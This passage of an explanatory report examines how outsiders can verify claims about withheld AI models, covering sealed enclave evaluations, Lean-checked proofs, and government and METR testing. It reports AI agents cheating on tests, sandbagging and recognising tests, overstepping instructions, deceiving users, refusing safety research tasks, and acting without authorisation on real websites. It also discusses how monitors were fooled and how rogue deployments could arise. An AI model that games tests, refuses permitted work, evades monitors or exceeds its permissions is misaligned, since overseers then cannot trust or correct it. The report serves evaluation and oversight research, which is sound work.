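This kind of proof also protects only the company's secrets. The company has to run the model itself to make the proof, so it sees the evaluator's questions. That is fine for a public benchmark or a test that the evaluator will never use again, but not for questions that have to stay secret.

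### Pilots with real evaluators

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for working on data without seeing it, has organised the main trials of enclave evaluation between separate organisations. The first, in 2024, involved Anthropic and the UK government's AI Safety Institute. Neither organisation supplied anything secret. GPT-2, whose weights had been public for five years, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. The computers needed 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing, reading and approving the code.

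In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such test with real secrets on both sides. Two organisations evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had ever processed. These prompts covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

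In the test, both sides had secret code as well as secret data, which created a problem that the simpler enclave design mostly avoids. If Google can't read the evaluator's code, that code might copy the weights out of the enclave, and Google's code might do the same with the prompts. OpenMined lets each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list contains basic steps such as adding two arrays of numbers, and nothing that can send data over a network. Each side reads the rest of the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved it.

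Google could not fully keep to this because Gemini depends on proprietary code, and the team decided that rewriting it with open components would take too much work. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or confirm that it used only approved operations, and that AVERI went ahead knowing this. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code to confirm that the hashes match, because each build includes private signing keys.

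Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, on Google's cloud. The usual argument for an enclave is that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to cheat. This is much less reassuring to an evaluator when the cloud provider also owns the model.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) tells Google's readers that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a weaker claim, that Google would have had to subvert its own system to see them. This still improves on sending prompts through an interface, where a company may receive and keep them by accident, but it gives little assurance to someone who suspects Google of deliberate cheating.

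The announcement also refers readers to the technical report for the pilot's findings, but the report does not say how Gemini scored. AVERI's staff know the results because they decrypted and judged the model's answers. The report shows that a sealed test can be done, but not whether Gemini resists requests for help with weapons.

Further trials seem likely, since NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards. The technology also has to work on larger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single GPU, but the largest models need many, and the timing of messages between GPUs could leak information about a model's design. Trask and colleagues regard legal agreements and code review as the main obstacles now, as the 2024 trial suggested they would be.

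### Limits of a sealed test

An attestation or a zero-knowledge proof can establish that a certain model got a certain score on a certain test, but not that the test is sound. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, according to its page on the benchmark. An enclave would still have signed scores from the uncorrected version. Secrecy probably makes such errors harder to catch, since fewer people can see the questions. An evaluator can reduce the problem by having independent experts review the questions under confidentiality agreements, and by publishing old questions after replacing them.

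The model may also recognise the test and deliberately underperform, and the enclave will still record the low score. This matters more for safety than it did for o3, because a company that wants to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability benefits from a low score. Poor settings also lower the score. The December o3 gained almost 12 points on ARC-AGI-1 just from more attempts, so an evaluator testing for a dangerous ability should insist on ample computing power and report how much it used.

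Access to activations could help detect a model that is holding back, and Pour Demain's trial suggests that enclaves can provide it. But activations also carry information about the weights, so an evaluator who extracts enough of them may learn things the company wants to protect. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, proposes a standard interface that would pass on useful signals and limit how much leaves the enclave. According to the paper, the hardware is ready for this, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

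Another question, which came up with o3, is whether the sealed model is the one in use. Schnabl and colleagues' attested answers would settle this for customers, but only if the company ran its whole service in enclaves. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* discusses how a company might serve models that way. Even then, any further training changes the model's hash, so a company that updates its model every few weeks would need a new test each time, or customers would have to accept a score for a slightly different model. Models with the same weights can also behave differently, because filters, instructions and computing limits outside the model affect what it does, so the attestation would have to cover those as well.

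A model that a company uses only internally has no customers to receive attested answers, so the company could submit one checkpoint for a sealed test and give its researchers another. An evaluator would have to learn from records, staff or monitoring of the company's servers which model is running on them.

A sealed test doesn't guarantee publication either. In OpenMined's system, the company must approve the code before it runs, and the two sides agree beforehand who will receive the result, so the company could insist that only it sees the score. Schnabl and colleagues' public log avoids this by publishing the score automatically. But unless the evaluator keeps the questions sealed until the official test, a company could run the test privately first and take the official one only if it expected to pass.

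## Checking an unreleased model by what it produces

Outsiders can check some claims about a withheld model without testing it if the company publishes something the model produced. Mathematicians can check a proof regardless of who wrote it, and a program's maintainers can confirm a flaw without knowing how anyone found it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both made large claims that outsiders could at least partly check this way.

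### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September 2026, a model that the company had begun training on 28 August had already resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, as well as the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI gave no details of the hundred results, so mathematicians could not check them. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, but it did not release the model.

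The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 14 others needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but mathematicians will need months to work through the rest. But anyone could now look for mistakes in OpenAI's results, which was impossible in September.

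### What a proof checker verifies

About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean addresses what *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) calls a "trust bottleneck", which arises because no mathematician can personally verify everything they rely on. Someone writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the proof's author, or even follow the argument. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) adds that people can export proofs and check them independently.

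But the kernel does not check whether the theorem in the code is the one in the paper. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes a line of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody could prove it. A statement weaker than the theorem is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it. If the code excluded zero but covered only n = 4, for example, the statement would be true and much easier to prove than the full theorem.

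Xena reports that for about 38 (13%) of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, though a reader could easily assume so. Scientific American, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), described the results verified in Lean as "all but certain to be correct". That description is fair for what the code states, but not for everything in the accompanying paper.

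AI checkers can make the same mistake. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents translate a statistics paper's proofs into Lean and compare each statement with the paper before trying to prove it. In three published papers, the system found the errors that their authors had later corrected. When the same language model used Lean without this system, it reported some statements as proved that were narrower than the paper's.

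Comparing the statements is much harder for some results than for others. The most striking result in OpenAI's release concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says where the zeta function equals zero. OpenAI's model proved that the function has no zeros in part of the region where mathematicians had been unable to exclude them. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. By contrast, the computer-checked classification of finite simple groups from the company Axiom depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

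Buzzard's other three questions are whether the code compiles, whether it proves the stated theorem, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers had to fix one such bug in 2026. Compiling can also be an obstacle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

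The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed all four checks. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who made it with Claude, released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a human-readable paper. The next day, the Lean community certified that the code proves the hypothesis as stated in Lean's main library, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Nobody needed access to Claude to check the proof, or Anthropic's permission to report the result. Alpöge had announced a proof of the generalised hypothesis, which covers more functions than zeta, so the certificate confirms only part of his announcement.

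### What the proofs leave open about the model

A valid proof shows that someone or something at the company found it, but not how much the model did alone. OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all of the October results from a single prompt, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude towards the Riemann proof. An outsider with only the finished Lean code could not tell which of these two methods produced it.

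OpenAI's staff are very unlikely to have secretly done the mathematics, since no team of people could settle hundreds of open problems in a few weeks. But they might have chosen promising problems, suggested an approach, or discarded bad attempts. To rule this out, outsiders would need the prompts and the records of each run. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published prompts and short summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. OpenAI also said that the zeta result did not come from its standard procedure.

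The number of failures matters just as much. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on 372, or roughly 9%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. theHigherGeometer (2026) also passed on a rumour from unnamed sources that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get ten results it published in August, which would be a rate of 2%. These rates are hard to compare without knowing how OpenAI chose the problems, because a company can raise its success rate by picking easier ones.

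Mathematicians had asked for this information in advance. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) gives the recommendations of an advisory group of nine mathematicians, who drew on more than 600 survey replies. The group asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and estimated cost for every result, to explain how they chose the problems, and to say how many comparable problems the model had failed to solve. It also wanted results to go into repositories that no AI company controls.

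OpenAI said it had drawn on this advice, and it disclosed the number of problems attempted and the average amount of computing used. But it published the prompts for only a small fraction of the results and put the papers in its own online repository. It also rejected the group's request to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had helped to assemble the group. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says that its members are unpaid and can speak publicly about anything that isn't confidential. The group's open criticism of OpenAI's practice supports his claim that members can speak freely.

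Some results also need experts to judge what they mean in practice. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of methods for protecting data against quantum computers. The papers came with machine-checked proofs, but the proofs could not show whether systems already in use were at risk. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers concluded that the main result does not break the US standards built on lattices, though they expected others to improve on it. The panel could judge this from the mathematics without needing access to the model.

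### Mythos Preview and the software flaws

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The people who maintain this software are well placed to check such a claim, because they know the code and have no reason to fix a flaw that isn't there.

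Software developers confirmed some of the claims about the model. The maintainers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, fixed a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years until the model found it. Mozilla, which had access to the model, reported fixing 271 flaws that the model had found in the Firefox browser. These fixes are good evidence that the model can find real flaws, but they do not show how many false alarms people had to sort through first.

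When Anthropic made the announcement, more than 99% of the flaws it said the model had found were still unpatched, and describing them would have helped attackers. For some of these, it published hashes, which commit a company to a file without revealing it, and promised to release the files later. Until Anthropic releases a file, its hash shows only that the company had the file by the time it published the hash. The file might describe a serious flaw, a trivial one or a mistake. Once the file is released, outsiders can check that flaw, but they still have to take the total on trust unless every flaw has a hash.

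The security company AISLE questioned how special Mythos was. It showed small open-weight models code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, and they identified much of what was wrong. This weakens any suggestion that only a withheld model can recognise such flaws. It is much weaker evidence that small models can find them, because AISLE had already picked out the relevant code from a very large program. A fairer comparison would give the small models whole programs, including plenty of code without flaws, and count false alarms as well as the flaws found. Government institutes have tested Mythos models directly, which avoids some of these problems.

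### Why it is easier to prove an ability than to rule one out

One valid proof of an open problem shows that a model can produce such a proof, at least with whatever help it had. It is harder for a company to show that its model cannot do something dangerous, because the next attempt might succeed even after many failures.

A failure may also reflect how hard the tester tried. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that an average October result cost between $100 and $1,000. An evaluator who spent only that much would probably have recorded Navier–Stokes as beyond the model. The model also made no reported progress on about 3,600 problems under OpenAI's procedure, but it might solve some of them with more time or expert guidance.

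Published work is even less useful for checking a model's tendencies. A company chooses what to publish, and a model that wrote hundreds of correct proofs might also have deceived its users or tampered with its monitoring. To check a claim that a model rarely or never misbehaves, someone has to give it many tasks and count how often it does.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 3,000 independent tasks and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

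(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3.0 / 3,000 = 0.1%

The 3.0 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. But the clean record does not rule out a rate of 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 failures over ten million tasks. To bring the bound down to one expected failure in ten million tasks, the evaluator would need about 30 million clean trials.

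The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 tasks are really 30 scenarios, each with 100 small changes of wording, and the model behaves the same way throughout a scenario, the evaluator has closer to 30 trials and the upper bound rises to almost 10%.

It also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in real use, which is false if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Suppose a model fails on 1% of real tasks, recognises 99% of tests, and never fails on a test it recognises. Its failure rate in testing is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. The chance of no failures in 3,000 tests is about 74%, so the evaluator will probably report that the failure rate is below 0.1%. In ten million real tasks, the model would fail about 100,000 times.

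Of those 3,000 tests, only the 30 or so that the model did not recognise provide information about its behaviour in real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate there is about 10%. The evaluator usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised, so they cannot make this correction with any confidence. If the model recognised every test, a million more of the same kind would provide no information about how often it fails in real use. Making tests harder to recognise helps much more than adding more tests. If the model recognised only half of the original 3,000, the upper bound would fall to 0.2%.

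## Outside testing of models before release and inside companies

Mathematicians could check OpenAI's proofs without access to the model that wrote them. But an outsider has to test a withheld model directly to find out what it does when someone asks it to break into a network or leaves it to work unsupervised. Two government institutes and several private organisations run such tests before companies release their models, and sometimes on models that companies never release, but they all depend on the companies' cooperation.

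### What government testers receive

The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI tests models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" and had tested more than 30 by October 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator with the power to compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The AI minister has since defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

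The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST and also works through agreements with companies. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By the time CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Some of these covered leading models that remained unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

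Both institutes can test models with fewer safeguards than ordinary customers get. Companies frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and AISI can test with a company's cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous hacking requests) switched off. Low scores in these tests are more informative because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

In summer 2026, AI agents with internet access and reduced safeguards took unauthorised actions on real websites and accounts during outside cyber tests. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it handles testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. Tighter terms are sensible, but they may make tests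 less realistic, since a real attacker would have internet access.

Time also limits outside testing. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published in October 2024, describes three tiers of testing that the institute was working towards. Automated tests would take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If the results were worrying, staff would spend another one to two weeks trying to draw out the model's abilities by hand. If there was a large jump in ability, outside experts would spend several weeks on further work, possibly including studies of whether the model helps people do harmful tasks. An evaluator with only a week, as some had for Claude Sonnet 4, would barely finish the first tier. AISI thought at the time that the science was too young for any of these tests to certify a system as safe.

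AISI publishes many of its results, including some that companies would probably prefer to keep private. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models. This suggests that companies can't easily block unfavorable results, though they may still have some say. The public learns less from CAISI. Its agreements allow testing in classified environments, and NIST's announcement contains no commitment to publish results. Classified evaluations may help officials, but the public can't check them.

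### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, and published the results. It used hacking challenges and two "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system.

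| Test | Tester and version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 35 public hacking challenges | Anthropic | 100% |
| CyberGym, 1,507 known software flaws to reproduce | Anthropic | 83% |
| Expert-level hacking challenges | AISI, first version | 73% |
| The Last Ones | AISI, first version | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | AISI, later version | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | AISI, first version | Not solved |
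| Cooling Tower | AISI, later version | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |

Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on Anthropic's own tests, and Anthropic said in the system card that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the strongest models. AISI's harder tests therefore added new information. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that on The Last Ones, one of AISI's tests, the model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. This supports Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. It doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company, because AISI's test ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

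The system card also summarises tests by unnamed outside partners on "an early snapshot" of the model. They reported the first solution of a corporate network range and a failure on an industrial one. AISI also reported both results, so the partners probably were AISI or included it. Anthropic used the failure as evidence of the model's limits, writing that it "bounded" the size of the improvement.

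AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it then received a newer checkpoint, which solved Cooling Tower. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's partners received this stronger version in April. So the published limit came from a weaker model than the one in use.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement on one range. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be chance. Epoch AI's analysis, which combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, is better evidence. It found that the early version of Mythos was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend in AI models' cyber abilities (plausibly 3 to 13 months). Some commentators who thought Anthropic had exaggerated were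 comparing GPT-5.5 with the early version.

Testing an early checkpoint can also make the final model look worse than it is. Anthropic says all the severe incidents of reckless behaviour it observed came from earlier versions of Mythos Preview, before some of its most effective training. An outsider who tested one of those versions might have underestimated the final model's abilities and overestimated its tendency to break rules.

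Short deadlines mostly lower test scores. One outside evaluation gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and the model rediscovered four of the five key ideas, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week for the same work. Anthropic describes the evaluation as "severely time constrained" and its result as a lower bound. A lower bound can show that the model has an ability, but it can't establish Anthropic's safety claim, which was that the model fell short of a threshold for automating AI research.

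Anthropic based this claim mainly on its own daily use of the model and conceded that it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". For the later Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that outside testing by METR, a non-profit evaluator, was "consistent with" its conclusion about AI research. That wording is weaker support than it sounds, since a short test that found no evidence either way would also be consistent with the conclusion.

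### What OpenAI's testers sign

OpenAI has published more than most companies about its terms for private evaluators. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes contract excerpts. Some evaluators run their own tests on early checkpoints. OpenAI may also give them versions with fewer safeguards, access to the model's chain of thought, or a guarantee that it won't keep their data. Other outsiders review OpenAI's methods or try the model on problems from their own field.

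When a test is too expensive to repeat, it can be better for outsiders to review its methods. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to see how dangerous an attacker could make them. Outside reviewers examined the method and results over several weeks and recommended changes. OpenAI published the recommendations it adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others, so readers can judge its response.

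All evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements. Under one excerpted clause, they must submit any publication to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular. Critical evaluators can therefore publish, but it is unclear from these approvals whether OpenAI has ever refused anyone. The agreement's terms are also confidential, so an evaluator would normally need permission to disclose them.

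The contract defines non-public models to include "versions and snapshots" that OpenAI has not released to the general public. Suppose an evaluator finds that a checkpoint lies to its users, and OpenAI then trains it further and releases the improved version. The old checkpoint is still non-public, so the evaluator still needs permission to report the finding. Under another excerpt, researchers can publish results from the version on general sale without approval, but repeating the test on that version may find nothing wrong. Confidentiality also lapses after two years under that excerpt, except for trade secrets, but by then the finding would be mostly of historical interest.

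OpenAI offers to pay its evaluators, either directly or with free use of its models, though some evaluators decline payment. OpenAI says payment never depends on the result. This removes the most obvious incentive to please the company, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract.

### How a correct score can mislead

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) asks evaluators to specify whether they are measuring the most a model can do, comparing models under equal conditions, or testing how well safeguards withstand attack. Each purpose needs a different "harness", meaning the software, tools and instructions that let a model carry out a task. A fixed harness makes comparisons fair but may understate what a model can do with better tools.

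Results also depend on how much computing the tester uses. Raising the budget in AISI's cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the top budget. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators report such results as lower bounds. Effort matters in tests of safeguards too. AISI's experts built a custom harness to automate an attack on GPT-5.5's cyber protections, and the attack worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI supplied. A tester who tried only a few simple prompts might have concluded that the protections worked.

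Models can also cheat on tests. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Its staff then read the transcripts and found that some of the successes exploited flaws in the tests. Excluding those cut the estimate to about 6 hours. AISI has found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability. Models searched online for solutions or attacked the system that hosted the test, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and AISI saw no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. Cheating inflates a model's score, so a test meant to show that the model lacks a dangerous skill errs on the side of caution, but cheating is also evidence against any claim that the model follows rules.

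The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if it had information that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 answered almost every question correctly. However, in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples without the incentive. It may have answered honestly because it recognised what Apollo was testing.

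The other 48% of samples, where Apollo saw no such signs, are more reassuring. GPT-5.5 got nearly everything right overall, so it must have got nearly all of these right too. This would be strong evidence if a model always wrote down its suspicions, but it might not.

The advice in OpenAI's playbook is good, and much of it makes evaluators more likely to find dangerous abilities. For example, OpenAI asks them to run its models at least once through Codex, its coding agent, because a bare interface can make a model look weaker. But the playbook doesn't settle how outsiders should test for tendencies such as deception, or change who decides what they may publish.

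### METR's report on four companies

METR studies what AI agents can do on their own and whether people could stop them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The report assesses whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without any person's knowledge or permission.

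Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought. The companies also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. This addressed the identity problem better than most outside tests do, because METR assessed the models each company used internally instead of the ones it sold.

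METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their private facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. OpenAI's published terms from three months earlier had required written approval, so METR was more independent, at least on this project.

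METR's *Progress Report* (2026) groups its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR assessed means using four of its own benchmarks, two others and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

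METR drew its evidence on agents' motives from published incidents, incidents that companies reported privately, and cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to benchmarks of models' tendencies and to staged demonstrations of misalignment. Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions in order to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain lasting power.

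The opportunity for harmful behaviour depended on the companies' monitoring systems, which had caught many instances of it but varied in quality. A METR researcher inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors there with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR also concluded from architectural information that none of the four companies' best models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them out. An agent that planned something complicated would therefore probably leave a plan for a monitor to read.

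METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make it highly robust. It judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this to change considerably within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

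Some of the evidence still depended on what the companies told METR. They said they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible, which matters because such training could teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning while doing something else. METR tested how misleading the reasoning could be, but experiments on a finished model cannot establish how a company trained it. There were no known attempts to gain power, but METR relied on the companies to detect and report them, so it would not have learned of an incident that nobody noticed or that a company did not disclose.

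METR acknowledges that a company could leave the project silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information. Readers therefore know that four companies stayed, but not whether any others began and withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise private facts, and METR flagged this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says that, except where the report notes otherwise, nobody removed private information important to those conclusions, but that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

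METR held back in other ways to protect its relationships with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Any careful author might cut such claims, but outsiders have to trust METR's judgement about which ones qualified. METR stands by its conclusions, and the report is unflattering enough to make that credible, but the report shows what four companies would accept more than what a demanding auditor would ask for.

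### Whether testing behaviour is enough

AISI has also tested models' tendencies by giving them safety research tasks in a simulated AI company and watching for sabotage. The models tested included pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. In an earlier round with four models, Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, but a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and the released Sonnet 4.5 often refused to do the research. When a model refuses, evaluators cannot observe how it would have done the work.

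Seth and Sankarapu would object that even a full set of clean results could come from a model that was hiding something. They also apply this objection to governance. For 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, they compared the access that each one's evidence assumes with the access that independent evaluators normally get, and they call the difference the "audit gap". For each of the seven examples they examined most closely, evaluators lacked the access needed to check at least one claim. They acknowledge that the coding requires judgement, because few laws specify how to verify a model's aims.

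They propose giving evaluators access to the model's internals before release. Evaluators could train simple detectors on the model's activations, copy activations from one run into another to see which ones cause a behaviour, or compare the model before and after a stage of training. They cite a blind contest in which teams with interpretability tools were much better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the data.

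METR's report suggests that it may be enough for an evaluator to show that a model with a hidden aim could not yet conceal it well or do much damage, without proving that the aim is absent. To leave the same record as a harmless model, such a model has to recognise tests, behave well in all of them and keep its plans out of the reasoning that evaluators read. These are abilities, which behavioural tests are good at measuring. If agents are poor at stealth and can't think through a hard problem without writing it down, one with a dangerous aim would probably have revealed it at some point.

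The reply is persuasive for early 2026, but it has two weaknesses. First, a model that deliberately underperformed would also appear bad at stealth, so measuring its ability partly assumes that it is honest, which is the point in question. METR's use of evidence from agents' everyday work helps, since a model would have to underperform there too. Second, the argument will stop holding as models improve, and GPT-5.5's suspicions in Apollo's test suggest that models may already be able to recognise tests.

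Seth and Sankarapu are therefore right about claims that a model has no hidden objective. But they seem to go too far when they treat claims about the limits of a model's catastrophic abilities the same way, because METR did establish such a limit, though only a temporary one. METR needed private information about architecture and monitoring to do this, and prompts alone would not have been enough.

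Monitoring a model in use can reveal behaviour that a short test misses. Anthropic ran a new 24-hour alignment review before using Mythos Preview more widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute still considers testing before deployment necessary, but would rely more on releasing a model in stages, monitoring it and repeatedly renewing permission to use it. Outsiders could check a safety claim based on such monitoring only if the company showed them its records.

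## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's written arguments about risk five times, and each time Anthropic showed it evidence that was not public. METR agreed with Anthropic's risk rating in all five reviews, but its reasons for agreeing changed, and twice it thought the evidence in Anthropic's report fell well short of supporting the conclusion.

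| Review | Anthropic's claim | What METR saw beyond the public version | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted drafts, written answers, staff interviews | Agreed |
| March 2026 | The same for Opus 4.6 | Five redacted passages, an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed, with doubts about some supporting claims |
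| May 2026 | The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Additional private materials | Agreed, but not because of Anthropic's evidence |
| October 2026 | Misalignment risk is low | The internal version of the report | Agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November 2026 | The risk from automated research is low | The internal report, company data, about fifteen interviews | Agreed, but thought the models might have crossed an early-warning threshold |

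### The pilot report

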